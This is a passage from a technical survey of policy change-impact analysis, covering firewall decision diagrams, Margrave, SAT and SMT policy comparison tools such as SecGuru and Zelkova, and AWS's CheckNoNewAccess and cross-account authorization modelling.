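Swapping two rules can affect far fewer packets than the rules match. Chen and colleagues give an example of a policy with two fields, each from 1 to 10. The first rule decides every packet with 1–5 in the first field. The second permits the 48 packets with 1–6 in the first field and 3–10 in the second. The third denies the 15 packets with 6–10 in the first field and 1–3 in the second. The second and third rules overlap only on the packet with the values 6 and 3, so swapping them changes the decision on that packet alone.

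When an administrator makes several edits together, adding up their separate effects can give the wrong answer. For example, deleting one rule may expose packets that a newly inserted rule then captures. Comparing the first version with the final one avoids this problem.

An extended version of the work, Liu's *Firewall policy change-impact analysis* (2012), came out in a journal five years later. Liu tested the algorithms on real and synthetic firewall policies and concluded that they were efficient enough for administrators to use repeatedly while designing and maintaining a policy. He also noted that the algorithms apply to other systems of ordered rules, such as the access lists in routers.

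### Why the diagrams stay small

This efficiency is surprising because a firewall decision diagram could become very large. The ranges that n rules specify for one field have at most 2n endpoints, which divide the field into at most 2n − 1 intervals. If every node had that many edges, the tree for a policy with d fields would have (2n − 1)ᵈ paths, or about 10³³ for 1,000 rules and 10 fields.

In *Rules in Play*, Wahdwa, Pal and colleagues (2015) showed that no diagram can reach this number. They count the rules "in play" at each point, meaning those that at least one packet on that path matches. If one rule covers values 10–110 of the first field and another covers 20–120, both are in play from 20 to 110, but only the first from 10 to 19 and only the second from 111 to 120. The outer two edges have one rule left each, so they never need to branch again.

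In the worst case, the number of rules in play rises by one with each successive edge until it reaches n, then falls by one at a time until a single rule is left. If f(n, d) is the largest possible number of paths, then for n and d greater than 1:

f(n, d) = 2 · [f(1, d−1) + f(2, d−1) + … + f(n−1, d−1)] + f(n, d−1)

with f(n, 1) = 2n − 1 and f(1, d) = 1. For three rules and two fields, this gives 2 × (1 + 3) + 5 = 13 paths, compared with 25 under the older formula. The researchers also constructed a policy that reaches the new limit, so nobody can lower it without assuming something more about the rules.

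For 1,000 rules and 10 fields, the limit is still about 2.8 × 10²⁶. According to Wahdwa and colleagues, real diagrams stay manageable because of the kind of rules that administrators write. Many rules specify a single value for a field, such as port 25, and a single value can't partly overlap with anything. Many others accept any value for a field, so they don't divide it. Some fields are also narrow. The IP version number has four bits, so a node that tests it can have at most 16 edges, however many rules there are.

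If every rule specifies a single value for a field, n rules produce at most n edges, but if one of them covers a wide range instead, the maximum returns to 2n − 1. For example, rules for 1–10, 3 and 7 divide the field into five parts.

The researchers calculated how these three features lower the limit and checked the results on about two million generated policies, none of which exceeded it. They argue that practical firewalls have these features based on earlier observations about how people write rules, but they did not measure the diagrams of working firewalls. Their explanation is plausible, but the experiment supports the formulas more directly than it supports the claim about practice.

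Hamilton and colleagues give a complementary reason: the number of fields hardly grows. Elmallah and Gouda had proved that a dozen problems in firewall analysis are NP-complete, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Their proof requires an unlimited number of packet fields, whereas most work on firewalls considers five, and Hamilton and colleagues assume 10 to 12 at most. With the number of fields fixed, the size of the diagram grows only as a power of the number of rules, but the diagram can still be large. With five fields and 1,000 rules, the simple formula allows about 3 × 10¹⁶ paths.

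Access-control policies of the kind that Margrave analysed have many attributes with few possible values each. The conference manager's policy had 50 yes/no attributes, so the reassurance about a small, fixed number of fields does not apply to it. That reassurance also does not apply to some firewalls, because the result of Hamilton and colleagues assumes that rules compare numbers and never test individual bits. Cisco's access lists, which Hazelhurst analysed, use masks that can ignore any chosen bits of an address. A mask that ignores only the second of an address's four parts matches 256 separate addresses, and each would need its own interval.

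### Asking Margrave about several policies at once

An edit to one firewall may not change what gets through a network. Suppose that traffic has to pass an outer firewall and then an inner one. Let A(x) mean that the outer firewall permits packet x before an edit, A′(x) that it permits x afterwards, and B(x) that the inner firewall permits it. The edit gives packet x new effective access only if

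A′(x) AND NOT A(x) AND B(x).

If the inner firewall already denies everything that the edit lets through, no packet satisfies this formula. In many networks, a device between the two firewalls rewrites addresses, so the inner firewall receives a different packet, y. The administrator then has to ask whether there are packets x and y such that the device turns x into y, the outer firewall newly permits x, and the inner one permits y. This question involves a relation between two packets, which is hard to express as a list of yes/no attributes of one request.

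Around 2010, Margrave's developers rebuilt the tool on first-order logic, which has variables that stand for objects, relations between those objects, and the phrases "there is" and "for every". An administrator could use the new Margrave to ask about one rule, a whole policy, two versions of a policy, or a network of several policies.

Queries about single rules help explain a change. A formula can distinguish a rule that matches a packet from the rule that decides it, which is the first one that matches. In the three-rule firewall, the partner organisation might complain that its computer at address 65 still cannot connect to port 22. The administrator can ask which rules before the inserted one match the blocked packet, and the answer is rule 1. In 2005, Fisler and colleagues had wanted to trace changes back to the part of the policy that caused them, and these queries partly do that.

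Margrave answers a query with scenarios. A scenario is a small collection of objects and the relations between them that make the query true. For the inserted firewall rule, a scenario might contain one packet from source 55 to port 22. For a conference system, it might contain a reviewer, a paper, and the fact that the reviewer wrote the paper.

Whether a list of scenarios is complete depends on how large a scenario might need to be. Suppose an administrator asks whether any reviewer can read a paper despite having a conflict of interest, and adds the constraint that anyone who wrote a paper has a conflict with it. If a scenario with 500 people and papers satisfies the query, the administrator could remove everything except one reviewer and one paper that satisfy it. The query would still be true of those two, and the constraint would still hold, because a statement that is true of every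 object in a collection stays true when the collection shrinks. So if any scenario exists, there is one with two objects.

If a query uses no functions (operations that produce one object from another), begins with k "there is" claims followed only by "for every" claims, and names c particular objects, Margrave only needs to search scenarios with up to k + c objects. Any larger scenario that satisfies the query contains one within that limit that also satisfies it. An empty result therefore proves that the edit never has the effect in question.

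The argument fails if a "there is" comes after a "for every". For example, a constraint might require every reviewer to have a supervisor who is also a reviewer. Removing people might remove someone's supervisor, and restoring that person requires another supervisor, and so on. A loop of supervisors would end this chain, but other constraints can rule out loops, and there is no general limit on the scenario's size. The search then needs a maximum size, and if it finds nothing, a larger scenario may still exist. Fisler and colleagues had raised this objection to Alloy. The new Margrave avoided the problem for queries of the bounded kind, which include whether some request receives a different decision.

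The newer Margrave was slower than the older one, which could compare two finished diagrams in milliseconds. The newer version translates each query into a formula with yes/no variables and passes it to a satisfiability solver, a program that searches for values that make the formula true. A relation between two objects needs a variable for every ordered pair, so a search with 10 objects needs 100 variables for each such relation, and one with 20 needs 400.

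A diagram also represents all the changed requests at once, while a solver finds scenarios one by one. If each scenario gave an exact address and port, the solver would produce 90 scenarios for the three-rule example, while the diagram gives two ranges. The diagram therefore gives the better answer for a single firewall that doesn't rewrite addresses. First-order logic is worth using when the question involves several policies, or relations between people and things.

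As in the 2005 version, an administrator still has to supply facts such as "everyone over 21 is also over 18", because plain first-order logic has no built-in rules for numbers. "For every" statements like this one do not affect the size limit.

### Generating tests from deliberate changes

All these tools start from an edit that somebody wants to make. In 2007, Evan Martin and Tao Xie applied the same analysis to edits made only to generate tests for a single policy. Testers send a policy requests and check whether the decisions are right, but writing those requests by hand is tedious and tends to leave parts of the policy untested.

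The procedure creates altered versions of the policy whose differences depend on a particular part, such as one rule. Margrave then compares the versions, and each request whose decision changes becomes a candidate test. The last step discards tests that exercise no additional part of the policy.

Reversing a rule's decision shows why this works. Under first-applicable, the reversal changes the decision on exactly the packets in Eᵢ, the ones that the rule decides, so any example request from the comparison must exercise that rule. In the three-rule firewall, reversing rule 2 changes 80 of the 10,000 packets, those to port 25 from sources outside 60–79. A random packet would have a 0.8% chance of being one of them. In a real firewall, where a rule may name one address out of four billion, the chance can be negligible. If the comparison finds no changed request, the rule never takes effect.

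Martin and Xie measured coverage, the share of a policy's parts that at least one test exercises, and planted faults in policies to see whether the tests would expose them. Their tests did better than random requests on both measures.

Coverage is a weak guarantee, however. In the grades example from 2005, one rule might give teaching assistants access to internal grades and, by mistake, external grades. A single test in which an assistant views an internal grade would cover the rule and pass, so the mistake would go unnoticed. Comparing the policy before and after the edit would show the access to external grades too.

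Tests of this kind also have trouble with rules that are missing, since nobody can alter a rule that is not there.

Chen and colleagues later used tests to repair firewalls. They generated packets by solving the conditions of individual rules, so that the tests covered all or most of the rules. Administrators then marked which decisions were wrong. At each step, the program tries reordering rules, adding or deleting a rule, and changing a rule's condition or decision. It makes the repair that leaves the fewest failed tests and continues until none fail.

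The experiment used policies from 40 real firewalls, with one to five faults of the same type planted in each. When the faults were wrong order, wrong decisions or superfluous rules, and a policy had at most four of them, the program corrected every wrongly decided packet in more than 53.2% of the faulty policies. It did not perform satisfactorily on missing rules or wrong conditions.

A repair can pass all the tests and still change the decisions on many packets they don't cover. In the two-field policy from the same paper, the fourth rule permits packets with 7–10 in the first field and 4–8 in the second. In one failed test, the packet with the values 8 and 5 should have been denied. Reversing the fourth rule's decision makes this test pass without breaking any others, but it changes the decision on 20 packets, only one of which is in the tests. Comparing the policy before and after the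 repair would show the administrator all 20.

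## 2014 to 2018: comparing cloud policies with constraint solvers

Firewall rules test numbers of fixed length, but policies for cloud services also test names. Amazon Web Services (AWS) identifies every file, message queue and program by a string of characters. A policy can cover many of them with one pattern. For example, `cs240/*` covers every file whose name begins with `cs240/`, including files that don't exist yet.

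Margrave's original method handles such patterns badly because it uses one yes/no variable for each attribute value. Suppose an edit replaces `cs240/*` with `cs240/Exam*`. The new pattern matches only some of the files the old one did, so the edit can only remove access. But if the two patterns are unrelated variables, the comparison includes requests that match the new pattern but not the old one, and it reports new access that cannot exist. An administrator could exclude those requests with an environment constraint, but a policy with 100 patterns has 4,950 pairs to consider. Conditions on addresses, dates and numbers cause the same problem.

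An SMT solver avoids this because its formulas can contain strings and numbers as well as yes/no variables. A request's file name becomes a single variable, and the solver can deduce that any name beginning with `cs240/Exam` also begins with `cs240/`.

### Yes/no formulas with a size limit

*Automated Verification of Access Control Policies Using a SAT Solver* (Hughes and Bultan, 2008) describes a tool that compares two XACML policies. The tool divides the requests to each policy into three sets: those the policy permits, those it denies and those that end in an error. It then translates the comparison into a Boolean formula, and a satisfiability solver looks for a request that is in one of the first policy's sets but not in the matching set of the second. If the solver finds one, the tool returns it as a counterexample.

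In one example, a policy lets people vote if they are at least 18 and have not voted yet. A second policy lets people see the current results, and permit-overrides combines the two. The tool then checks whether the combined policy still denies everyone the age rule should stop. It doesn't, because a 17-year-old who has already voted can vote again by asking to vote and to see the results in the same request.

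Strings and whole numbers can be arbitrarily long or large, so the tool considers only a limited number of values for each attribute. This can hide errors. For example, an analysis limited to strings of up to five characters includes the action "vote" but not "getresult", so it misses the 17-year-old. Hughes and Bultan also turned each comparison of numbers into a separate yes/no variable, so the solver may return people of impossible ages, as Margrave could.

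On the conference manager's policy from the 2005 study, the solver never took more than 15 milliseconds, although the whole process took about one to three seconds per question. The tool spent most of that time reading the policy and producing the formula, and it repeated both steps for every question. On the same computer, Margrave took 1.1 seconds to build its diagram and then answered each question almost instantly. But it could not process the voting policy because it did not support the comparison with 18.

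### Microsoft's comparison of network rules

Network addresses and ports have a fixed number of bits, so they need no such limit. Jayaraman, Bjørner and colleagues (2014), in *Automated Analysis and Debugging of Network Connectivity Policies*, described SecGuru, a tool that Microsoft used to check routers and firewalls in its cloud service, Azure. SecGuru gives its formulas to Z3, an SMT solver from Microsoft, which can treat a row of bits as a number. A rule becomes a few inequalities:

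```
10.20.0.0 ≤ source address ≤ 10.20.31.255
AND 157.55.252.0 ≤ destination address ≤ 157.55.252.255
AND protocol = 6
```

Azure's routers use first-applicable, and its packet filters use deny-overrides. SecGuru combines the routers' rules with the same recursive formula that Hazelhurst used in 2000. For both routers and filters, the formula's length grows linearly with the number of rules. Hazelhurst had to build a diagram of the whole policy, whereas SecGuru uses a solver to find packets that satisfy the formula.

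To compare two versions, SecGuru also uses Hazelhurst's pair of formulas, one for new access and one for lost access. A list of single packets would be of little use to an administrator, so the tool expands each one into a block. It can be followed on the three-rule firewall from the previous section, where the inserted rule let in 90 new packets:

1. The solver returns one changed packet, for example from source 55 to port 22.
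2. SecGuru widens the source in both directions for as long as every packet in the range has changed, which gives 50–59.
3. It widens the port in the same way, which gives 20–24.
4. It records this block of 50 packets, excludes it from the formula and asks the solver for another packet.

The second round produces a block with sources 50–59 and ports 26–29, which covers the other 40 packets, and the third produces no more blocks. SecGuru can also merge the two blocks into one line with two port ranges. Merging shortens the list more when several fields have gaps. If each of four fields has two separate ranges, a full list needs 16 blocks, while the merged list needs at most four lines.

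This removes much of the advantage decision diagrams had over solvers, which was representing all the changed requests at once. In tests on Azure's own policies, which had 200 to 1,000 rules, listing the differences took an average of 1.5 seconds as single blocks and 3 seconds as merged blocks. The researchers also compared pairs of unrelated artificial policies as a worst case. With 15,000 rules in each router policy, the merged list took almost an hour, but an administrator who edits a policy compares two versions that are nearly the same.

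In one example, an administrator adds a rule that permits "established" traffic from anywhere, so that replies to outgoing connections can get back in. SecGuru lists six kinds of newly permitted packet. None of them opens a new connection, which is what the administrator would want to confirm.

Azure also had a router policy that had grown to more than 3,000 rules over years of improvised edits, and updates to it often caused outages. The team cut it to fewer than 1,000 lines without a major outage. They relied mainly on SecGuru's other mode, which checks a policy against written requirements. Before each change, they checked the new version against a growing list of connections that had to keep working. The success is therefore stronger evidence for property checking than for comparing versions.

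### From an AWS policy to a formula

Backes, Bolignano and colleagues (2018), in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, extended the approach to strings. They described Zelkova, a tool that Amazon built to analyse its customers' policies. (John Backes of Amazon is not the Backes who compared privacy policies in 2004.)

An AWS policy is a list of statements. Each statement has an effect, allow or deny, and lists the requesters, actions and resources it covers. It may also have conditions, for example on the network address from which a request comes. AWS combines the statements by deny-overrides and refuses any request that none of them covers. Zelkova's formula for a policy follows directly:

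```
policy = (allow₁ OR allow₂ OR …) AND NOT (deny₁ OR deny₂ OR …)
```

Each statement is itself a formula with one variable for the requester, one for the action and one for the resource:

```
statement = (requester matches one of the listed requesters)
        AND (action matches one of the listed actions)
        AND (resource matches one of the listed resources)
        AND (every condition holds)
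```

In a wildcard pattern, `*` stands for any number of characters and `?` for exactly one. Zelkova translates simple patterns into tests of how a string begins, how it ends and what it contains, because solvers handle these quickly. It uses regular expressions, a more general notation for patterns, when the simple tests would give wrong answers.

| Pattern | Zelkova's test |
|---|---|
| `cs2*/Exam*` | begins with "cs2" and contains "/Exam" |
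| `ab*bc` | begins with "ab", ends with "bc" and is not "abc" |
| `a*b*c*d` | matches a regular expression that fixes the order of the letters |

The second row needs the exception because "abc" begins with "ab" and ends with "bc" but has only one "b", and the pattern requires two. In the third row, simple tests would accept "acbd", which contains all four letters but has "c" before "b".

**Missing information.** A request may lack the attribute that a condition tests. Zelkova gives each such attribute a yes/no variable for whether it is present and another variable for its value. An ordinary condition requires both that the attribute is present and that its value matches. AWS also has conditions with the suffix `IfExists`, which require a match only if the attribute is present:

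```
ordinary condition:  present AND value = v
IfExists condition:  (NOT present) OR value = v
```

Adding the suffix to an existing condition in an allow statement can therefore give access to every request that lacks the attribute.

AWS writes a range of network addresses as an address followed by the number of leading bits that must match. In `11.22.33.0/24`, the first 24 of the 32 bits must match and the last 8 can be anything. Zelkova sets the last 8 bits of the request's address to zero and tests whether the result equals 11.22.33.0. For `11.22.0.0/16`, it sets the last 16 bits to zero and tests whether the result equals 11.22.0.0. The solver can then show that every address in the first range is also in the second. Changing the first range to the second would increase the number of addresses from 256 to 65,536.

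Numeric conditions become integer comparisons, so the solver can derive that anyone over 21 is also over 18. These comparisons stay simple because the policy language has no arithmetic.

### Two questions and five answers

To compare an old policy P with a new policy P′, Zelkova uses a solver to check whether any request satisfies "P and not P′", which would mean lost access, and whether any satisfies "P′ and not P", which would mean new access.

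| Can any request lose access? | Can any request gain access? | Verdict on the new policy |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | equivalent |
| no | yes | more permissive |
| yes | no | less permissive |
| yes | yes | incomparable |

Zelkova returns the fifth answer, "unknown", if a policy contains something the tool cannot translate or if the solver runs out of time, so an administrator cannot take it to mean "no change".

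Backes and colleagues illustrate the comparison with two policies for the files of a university course. Policy X has two allow statements. Students may read `cs240/Exam.pdf`, and teaching assistants may read both that file and `cs240/Answer.pdf`. Policy Y allows everyone to read `cs240/*` and denies students access to `cs240/Answer.pdf`. If "read" stands for AWS's action `getObject`, the formulas are:

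```
X = (action = read AND requester = students AND file = Exam)
    OR (action = read AND requester = tas AND (file = Exam OR file = Answer))

Y = (action = read AND file begins with "cs240/")
    AND NOT (action = read AND requester = students AND file = Answer)
```

Suppose an administrator replaces X with Y. A request loses access if X permits it and Y does not. X permits only reading two files, whose names both begin with `cs240/`, so Y's allow statement covers every request that X permits. Y could therefore refuse one of these requests only through its deny statement, which applies to students who ask for the answers. X never permitted students to read the answers, so no request loses access.

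For a request to gain access, Y must permit it and X must not. This one qualifies:

```
requester: visitor
action:    read
file:      cs240/Answer.pdf
```

The visitor's request matches Y's allow statement, and the deny statement does not apply because the visitor is not a student. Neither of X's statements mentions visitors. Y is therefore more permissive than X. Under Y, anyone on the internet except the students can read the exam answers. Backes and colleagues point out that Y also exposes other files in the folder, such as a class roster, even to students.

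The verdict depends on each request having a single requester name. If a request could carry two roles, as it can in XACML, a teaching assistant who is also a student could read the answers under X but not under Y. Some access would then be lost as well as gained, so the policies would be incomparable.

Zelkova's formula also treats a request that a statement denies the same as one that no statement covers. If an administrator adds a deny statement for contractors to a policy that never allowed them anything, the verdict is therefore "equivalent", although an edit of this kind removed the university auditor's access to grades. Finding that loss requires comparing effective access, with all the applicable policies in the formula.

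Zelkova can use the same two questions to check a requirement. The administrator writes the requirement as a second policy, in the policy language they already use, that permits everything acceptable. Zelkova then checks that the real policy is no more permissive. For example, if people should be able to read course files only from the university's network, the second policy would allow reading from that network and every other action from anywhere. Any request that only the real policy permits must then be an attempt to read from outside the network.

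### How quickly the solvers answer

Wildcards make the comparison PSPACE-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. In practice, Backes and colleagues found that Zelkova answered 99% of a random sample of one million queries within 160 milliseconds, including the time to read the policies and produce the formula. Some of these queries compared policies, and others ran built-in checks.

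Zelkova runs three solvers in parallel and uses the first answer. Z3 and CVC4 are general-purpose solvers. Amazon wrote the third, Z3Automata, as an extension of Z3 because small changes in a formula could leave the general-purpose solvers running forever. For example, both failed to determine whether any string matches `ab*b*b*b` but not `a*b*b*b`. No string does, because the first pattern requires everything the second does, plus one more "b".

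Z3Automata translates each pattern into a finite automaton, a machine that reads a string one character at a time and moves between a fixed number of states. Standard algorithms can combine two automata to determine whether any string matches both patterns, or one but not the other. These algorithms always finish in principle, but the automata can become very large.

To find out how often the third solver helped, Backes and colleagues sampled a million questions that had a satisfying request and a million that had none.

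| Fastest solver | Satisfying request exists | No satisfying request |
|---|---|---|
| Z3 | 959,543 | 965,092 |
| CVC4 | 39,932 | 34,908 |
| Z3Automata | 525 | 0 |

When no request satisfied the formula, its simple parts usually contradicted one another, so the solver didn't have to handle the difficult patterns. It did have to handle them when such a request existed, because the request had to satisfy every pattern.

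In 2018, AWS services and internal auditing tools called Zelkova between a few million and tens of millions of times a day. By 2022, Amazon was generating a billion solver queries a day. At that scale, even rare timeouts matter. If the check on whether a storage folder is public times out, Amazon's analysis counts the folder as public, and a security control may then block the folder's intended users. New versions of a solver are faster on some questions and slower on others, so Amazon kept the old version of CVC4 when it added a newer one.

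Stedi, a software company that runs on AWS, built its own version of the comparison with Z3 alone. In *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification*, Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov (2023) reported that it answered 90% of questions about 1,000 generated policies in less than 265 milliseconds each. The slowest took 12.6 seconds, and they had seen other cases take a minute or more. Their tool translates every wildcard into a regular expression, which is simpler to program than Zelkova's mixture but slower, and it leaves out conditions. Generated policies may be harder or easier than real ones, so these times are not directly comparable with Zelkova's. The results show that a small team can reproduce the core of the method from the published description.

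### A verdict without an example

In 2018, Zelkova returned only the verdict on a comparison. A solver that finds a formula satisfiable normally also produces values that satisfy it, and these describe an example request, but Zelkova did not pass them on. Backes and colleagues listed returning such examples as future work, along with suggesting policy repairs. Hughes and Bultan's tool had returned counterexamples ten years earlier, and SecGuru returned whole blocks of packets.

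For the course files, the administrator would have learned that Y is more permissive than X, but not that visitors could read the answers. The verdict is the same whether an edit admits one more person or everyone on the internet. An edit meant to grant access should produce "more permissive", so that verdict gives no warning of a mistake. In the 2005 grades example, the corrected edit would produce the same verdict as the careless one, which let teaching assistants assign external grades.

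An administrator could learn more from the verdict by writing a limiting policy that contains the old permissions and the intended additions. If the new policy were no more permissive than this limit, the edit would have granted nothing unintended. The careless edit would fail this comparison. However, the administrator would have to state precisely what the edit should add, and a failed comparison would still not identify the request responsible. Amazon later built a check for new access on the same kind of comparison, and other work summarised who has access.

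Many of Zelkova's first uses needed only a yes/no answer about a single policy. Amazon's storage console used Zelkova to label each folder "Public" or "Not public", and another service repeated such checks whenever a customer changed a policy.

### Whether simpler checks would do

In *Stop Guessing and Start Proving*, a 2022 conference talk, a student researcher from the University of California, Los Angeles, who also worked at a cloud-security start-up, described building a simplified version of Zelkova. The researcher argued that its formal guarantees are "likely unnecessary for the problem space", but still encouraged organisations to adopt such tools.

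Amazon's own figures lend this some support. The solver for difficult patterns was the fastest on only 525 of two million questions, and Backes and colleagues agree that such cases are generally rare. If most policies contain a few plain names and an occasional wildcard at the end, a short program might compare them well enough.

Such a program can even be safe, in that it never passes an edit that grants new access. Suppose it raises an alarm unless every allow statement in the new policy falls within a single allow statement in the old one, and every deny statement in the old policy falls within a single deny statement in the new one. If an edit passes, any request that the new policy permits matches an old allow statement. The request can't match an old deny statement, because it would then match a new one too. The old policy therefore also permitted it.

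The program can raise false alarms. Replacing policy Y with policy X gives no one new access, but the program raises an alarm because Y's deny statement has disappeared. It cannot detect that removing the permission for everyone made the deny statement unnecessary. Merging two neighbouring address ranges into one also causes a false alarm, because the merged range does not fall within either of the old ones. Administrators who see many such alarms may start to ignore them.

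Backes and colleagues criticise cruder checks, which can miss real access. Some AWS customers searched their policies for suspicious text, such as a wildcard in place of the requester. This search would catch policy Y, but it works less well on two message-queue policies that let any requester send messages on the condition that they come from a source called `mytopic`. The second policy differs only in adding the prefix `ForAllValues` to its condition, which makes the condition true when a request names no source. Anyone can therefore send messages to the second queue by leaving out the source.

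A search for wildcards flags both queues, although the first is not open to the world. If someone refines the search to accept a wildcard when a condition restricts the source, it accepts both queues and misses the open one. Further refinements could check for `ForAllValues` and `IfExists`, but each one builds more of the policy language's semantics into a program that was meant to work without them.

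The company Stedi wanted to know which roles could read and write customers' files, and expected every role to have both permissions or neither. The analysis found one role that had the permission `s3:Get*`, which includes reading files, but could not write them. A search for the exact name of the reading permission, `s3:GetObject`, would have missed it. Jeon and colleagues reported that roles with such partial permissions led to the most improvements in their policies. A program that understood wildcards could have found this role without a solver, so the case is stronger evidence against text searches than against simple programs in general.

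The objection is therefore strongest for organisations that keep their policies simple and can tolerate false alarms, and weaker for a provider such as Amazon, whose customers use every feature of the language and which encounters rare cases every day. Solvers have also become easier to use. At the same conference, Nick Jones, a security consultant at WithSecure, co-presented IAMSpy, which uses an SMT solver to prove whether a user or program can perform an action on an AWS resource.

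The student also warned in the talk that a verification result is only as strong as the specification behind it, and that Zelkova's comparison makes broad specifications hard to write. This is a fair criticism of using the tool to check requirements, but it has less force when an administrator compares two versions of a policy, because the old version serves as the specification.

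## 2019 to 2025: policy comparison as a check before deployment

Zelkova could compare two policies in a fraction of a second, fast enough to run a comparison on every edit. In November 2023, AWS added such a comparison, called CheckNoNewAccess, to IAM Access Analyzer, a tool from late 2019 that helps customers limit permissions. (IAM, or Identity and Access Management, is the part of AWS that handles policies.) In the launch notice, *IAM Access Analyzer introduces custom policy checks powered by automated reasoning*, AWS suggested that security teams automatically approve edits that pass and inspect the rest more closely.

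### A check for new access

CheckNoNewAccess takes an existing policy, a new policy and the policy type. The type is "identity" for a policy that grants permissions to users, groups or roles, or "resource" for one that grants permissions on something such as a storage bucket. The check returns PASS if the new policy allows no new access and FAIL if the policy "might allow new access", according to AWS's reference page, *CheckNoNewAccess*.

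Zelkova tested for both new and lost access. CheckNoNewAccess tests only for new access, so it merges Zelkova's four verdicts into two answers:

| Effect of the edit | Zelkova's verdict | CheckNoNewAccess |
|---|---|---|
| No change | equivalent | PASS |
| Only lost access | less permissive | PASS |
| Only new access | more permissive | FAIL |
| Both | incomparable | FAIL |

An edit that locks out every legitimate user therefore passes. The university's contractor rule, which stopped a visiting lecturer from viewing grades, would also pass. If an organisation approves passing edits automatically, nobody reviews these edits before they take effect. An administrator can find lost access by running the check again with the two policies swapped. A FAIL then means the old policy might allow something the new one does not. AWS charges for each check, so running it twice doubles the cost.

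AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* gives an example in which the old policy lets people start and stop only those virtual machines that carry a label with their own username. The new policy leaves out the condition:

```
old = (action = start OR action = stop) AND owner label = requester's username
new = (action = start OR action = stop)
```

CheckNoNewAccess returns FAIL because people can now stop machines that belong to colleagues or have no owner label. The edit added nothing to the policy's text, so a reviewer who looked only for added lines would have missed the new access.

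A FAIL result includes a message and a list of reasons, each of which has a description and can give the number or name of a statement. The web editor highlights the statement that grants new access, according to AWS's *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks*. The administrator can then revise the statement and repeat the check until no new access remains. The result has no field for an example request, so in the virtual-machine example, the administrator would learn which statement to look at but would still have to work out whose machines it now covers.

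Highlighting a statement helps even less when the edit deletes one. In the course-files example, policy Y has one statement that allows everyone to read `cs240/*` and another that denies students the exam answers. If an administrator deletes the denial, students can read the answers and the check should fail. But the editor cannot highlight the deleted statement, and the only one left is the permission for everyone, whose text has not changed.

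A FAIL may also be a false alarm. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) describes Zelkova's translation of policies into formulas as sound but not complete, so an analysis may report access that does not exist. AWS says only that CheckNoNewAccess uses "automated reasoning", but if it uses the same translation, that would explain the word "might". For a check on new access, a false alarm is safer than a missed grant.

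### Comparing with a fixed policy

Administrators can run the check by hand in the web editor, where it is optional, or make it part of the process for approving changes. In AWS's sample project, which does the latter, developers keep policies in a shared repository and propose each edit as a pull request that colleagues can review before merging. Opening a pull request starts two checks. If either fails, the system posts the result as a comment on the request, and the team uses it to decide whether to merge.

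The sample project does not compare the edit with the previous version. It supplies a fixed reference policy as the "existing" one. This policy permits everything except passing certain sensitive roles to an AWS service:

```
reference = NOT (action = iam:PassRole AND role is in "my-sensitive-roles/")
```

Passing a role to a service lets programs there act with that role's permissions. A developer who could pass an administrator's role might use it to gain permissions they were not directly granted. Since the reference policy permits everything except passing the sensitive roles, a new policy can exceed it only by allowing one of those roles to be passed.

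AWS then shows an edit that lets a program pass a role called `my-custom-admin-role`, which is in the sensitive group, and perform any database action that matches `dynamodb:Delete*`. The comparison with the reference policy fails only because of the role. A separate check, CheckAccessNotGranted, catches the database permission because the team had listed `dynamodb:DeleteTable` as a sensitive action and the wildcard includes it. If the team had compared the edit with the previous version, both permissions would have counted as new access.

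Comparing a new policy with the fixed reference turns change-impact analysis into property checking. The check can therefore catch a dangerous permission that was already in the old policy, but only if somebody listed it. It raises no alarm when an edit grants ordinary permissions, as many edits are meant to do. The reference also stays the same from one edit to the next, whereas a team that compares each version with the previous one makes every approved edit part of the next baseline.

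In June 2024, AWS (2024) announced two more checks of this kind, which test whether an updated policy grants public access or access to critical resources. Both checks compare the new policy with a requirement, so they don't need the old version.

### Three requests between two accounts

CheckNoNewAccess compares one policy with another, but several policies may apply to the same request, so the result for a single policy may differ from the requester's effective access. In *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine*, Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues (2025) give the example of a role called Ace, in account 111, that requests to read an object in a storage bucket called Photo, in account 222. The bucket can have a policy that names who may use it, and Ace can have a policy that lists what the role may do. Because the role and the bucket are in different accounts, both policies must allow the request.

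| Case | Bucket's policy | Ace's policy | Real decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | permits account 111 | none | deny |
| B | none | permits Ace to read Photo | deny |
| C | permits account 111 | permits Ace to read Photo | permit |

In case A, account 222 trusts account 111, but nobody in account 111 has given Ace permission. In case B, Ace's account permits the request, but the bucket's owner does not. In case C, the bucket's policy permits account 111 as a whole without mentioning Ace, and that account's administrator passes the permission on through Ace's policy.

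Running Zelkova on each policy and permitting the request if both results are positive gives the right decision in cases A and B, but the wrong one in C. In that case, Zelkova compares the requester's name, `111/Ace`, with the name in the bucket's policy, `111`. Because the names differ, it reports that the bucket's policy does not permit Ace.

No other way of combining the two results would work either. In both B and C, Zelkova finds that the bucket's policy does not permit Ace and that Ace's policy does, yet AWS refuses the request in B and permits it in C. A yes-or-no answer about whether the bucket's policy permits Ace leaves out the fact that the bucket's owner trusts account 111, which is what distinguishes the two cases.

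Suppose Ace has no permissions and an administrator in account 111 writes the policy that permits Ace to read Photo. If account 222 already trusts account 111, the edit leads from case A to case C, and Ace gains access. If the bucket has no policy, the result is case B, and Ace still cannot read anything. CheckNoNewAccess would receive the same two versions of Ace's policy in both situations, so it would return the same result. The bucket's owner can also end Ace's access by deleting the bucket's policy, without any edit in account 111.

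Analyzing only the bucket's policy can also mislead within a single account, because an explicit denial in the role's own policy overrides the bucket's permission.

### How the model handles delegation

Barnett and colleagues built a tool, IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer, that analyses the policies together. It still uses Zelkova to translate each policy into a formula, but it can apply the same policy to more than one requester. For the example above, the published outline of AWS's procedure amounts to this:

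```
if the bucket's policy denies account 111 or Ace,
   or Ace's policy denies Ace:                       refuse

delegated = the bucket's policy permits account 111
direct    = the bucket's policy permits Ace
own       = Ace's policy permits Ace

permit if own AND (direct OR delegated)
```

The tool evaluates the bucket's policy once as if Ace had made the request and once as if the account had. In case C, "direct" is false but "delegated" and "own" are true, so the answer is permit. In case A, "own" is false. In case B, both "direct" and "delegated" are false, and Ace's policy is not enough because an account can only pass on access that it has.

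Delegation works differently for other kinds of requester, and it can pass through several links. The tool has a small language for describing these procedures and translates them into a single formula for an SMT solver. The solver can then search over requests instead of deciding only one. To find new effective access, it looks for a request that satisfies the formula after an edit but not before, as in the earlier query about two firewalls in a row.

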